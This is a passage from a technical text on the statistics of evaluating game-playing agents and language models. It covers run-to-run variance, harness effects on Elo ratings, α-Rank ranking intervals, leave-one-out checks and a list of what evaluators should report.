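A score describes one particular trained program. If the claim is about the training method, the run is a sample as well. With R independent runs whose true scores have standard deviation ω, the variance gains a further term:

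ω²/R + τ²/K + σ²/n

Suppose ω is 3 percentage points. Comparing two methods with one run each then adds a standard error of 4.2 points to the difference, three times the 1.4 points from playing 1,000 games per agent. Five runs of each method would reduce the 4.2 points to 1.9. If a team trained five runs but published only the best, the published score would be about 3.5 points higher than a typical run's.

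Bakhtin and colleagues report one score per agent in their pool test, so the table can't show how large ω is. The spread between runs also depends on the pool. Two separately trained DORAs might score almost the same among human-like agents but very differently in a pool that contains an agent related to one of them.

A released language model's weights are fixed, and the harness is the more important source of variation. When Game Arena expanded, Plomecka and colleagues retested eight models with an updated harness. All eight gained between 21 and 101 Elo points, while the ratings of the 15 unchanged models shifted by −27 to +19. The 95% intervals extend only about 6 to 11 points on either side of a rating, so changing the harness can move a model far outside its interval.

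### Carrying payoff errors into a ranking

Small errors in a payoff table lead to small errors in a plain average, but they can abruptly change rankings computed from an equilibrium or a simulated population. Evaluators who use such rankings therefore need to work out how payoff errors affect the ranking itself.

*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) does this for α-Rank, which relies on a simulated population. In the version the paper uses, the ranking depends only on whether a player gains or loses by switching strategy, not on how much. Sampling error therefore matters when it might make a gain look like a loss, or the reverse.

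Their method starts with an upper and a lower limit for every entry in the table. For each agent, it finds the set of arrows within those limits that gives the agent the most weight and the set that gives it the least. These two weights are the ends of the agent's interval. The interval covers the worst case because it allows every entry to be wrong in the agent's favour at once. In a simulated soccer game with ten agents, the researchers show how the ranking intervals change as the payoffs become less certain.

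They also prove how many games are enough to get every arrow right. If payoffs lie between −M and M and every relevant gap is at least Δ, the number of games for each lineup must exceed

8 · (M²/Δ²) · ln(2 · S · k / δ)

where S is the number of lineups, k the number of players and δ the accepted chance of any mistake. Take ten agents in a two-player game, with a win worth +1/2 and a loss −1/2, and accept a 5% chance of a mistake. If every gap is at least 0.1, about 1,800 games per lineup are enough. If the smallest gap may be only 0.02, the number rises to about 45,000.

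An evaluator rarely knows the smallest gap in advance, so Rowland and colleagues also propose playing games for each comparison until the intervals for its two payoffs no longer overlap. The soccer example has 900 such comparisons, and the stricter versions of the procedure used up their budget of 100,000 games. All these guarantees apply only to the agents already in the table.

### Leaving out one opponent at a time

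Removing each opponent in turn and recomputing the score shows how much the result depends on the choice of opponents. The Diplodocus test needs no new games for this, because about 47% of the games that count contain no copy of a given baseline, and these are the games that a test with the other seven baselines would have produced. Using only these games raises the standard error from 0.95 to about 1.4 points. Chance alone would make the eight recomputed scores vary by about one point, so only changes of more than two or three points deserve attention.

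Removing a whole family of opponents is more informative when its members are alike, but it may require new games. For example, only about five of the 1,000 Diplodocus games would contain none of the five baselines that share its search algorithm.

Recomputing a result with one opponent or game left out at a time shows which ones the result depends on. When Plomecka and colleagues dropped each of their ten games in turn, the same four models always took the top four places. Zhang and colleagues ran the same check on their finding that switching Qwen3.8-Max from the OpenCode harness to Qwen Code helped it 29.7 points more in four spatial games than in the other six. Dropping one game at a time gave differences from 23.0 to 36.1 points, while resampling matches gave a 95% interval from 11.9 to 46.9. The researchers note that the range from dropping games is not a confidence interval.

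### What to report

Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, ask researchers to state which opponents an agent faced, what varied between trials, how many trials there were and how they combined the results. They also recommend measuring agents against unchanging opponents. The calculations above suggest a more specific list:

1. Name every opponent and its version, and say how the lineups were drawn and how copies of the tested agent entered the average.
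2. Give the number of games that counted, after any discarded ones, and the standard deviation of a single-game score.
3. Say whether ± means one standard error or a 95% interval, and whether the calculation treats seats, games, mirrored pairs or scenarios as independent.
4. For each important comparison, give the difference with its own standard error. Say whether it was planned in advance and how many others were made.
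5. If a reported best or worst result also determined which agent or opponent to report, measure it again with separate games.
6. Say whether the pool is the target or a sample from a wider class. If it is a sample, add a second standard error that includes the choice of opponents, and list the opponents that are related.
7. Show the score with each opponent left out in turn, and with each family of related opponents left out.
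8. Give the number of training runs, the score of each run and the rule for choosing among them. For language models, name the harness too.
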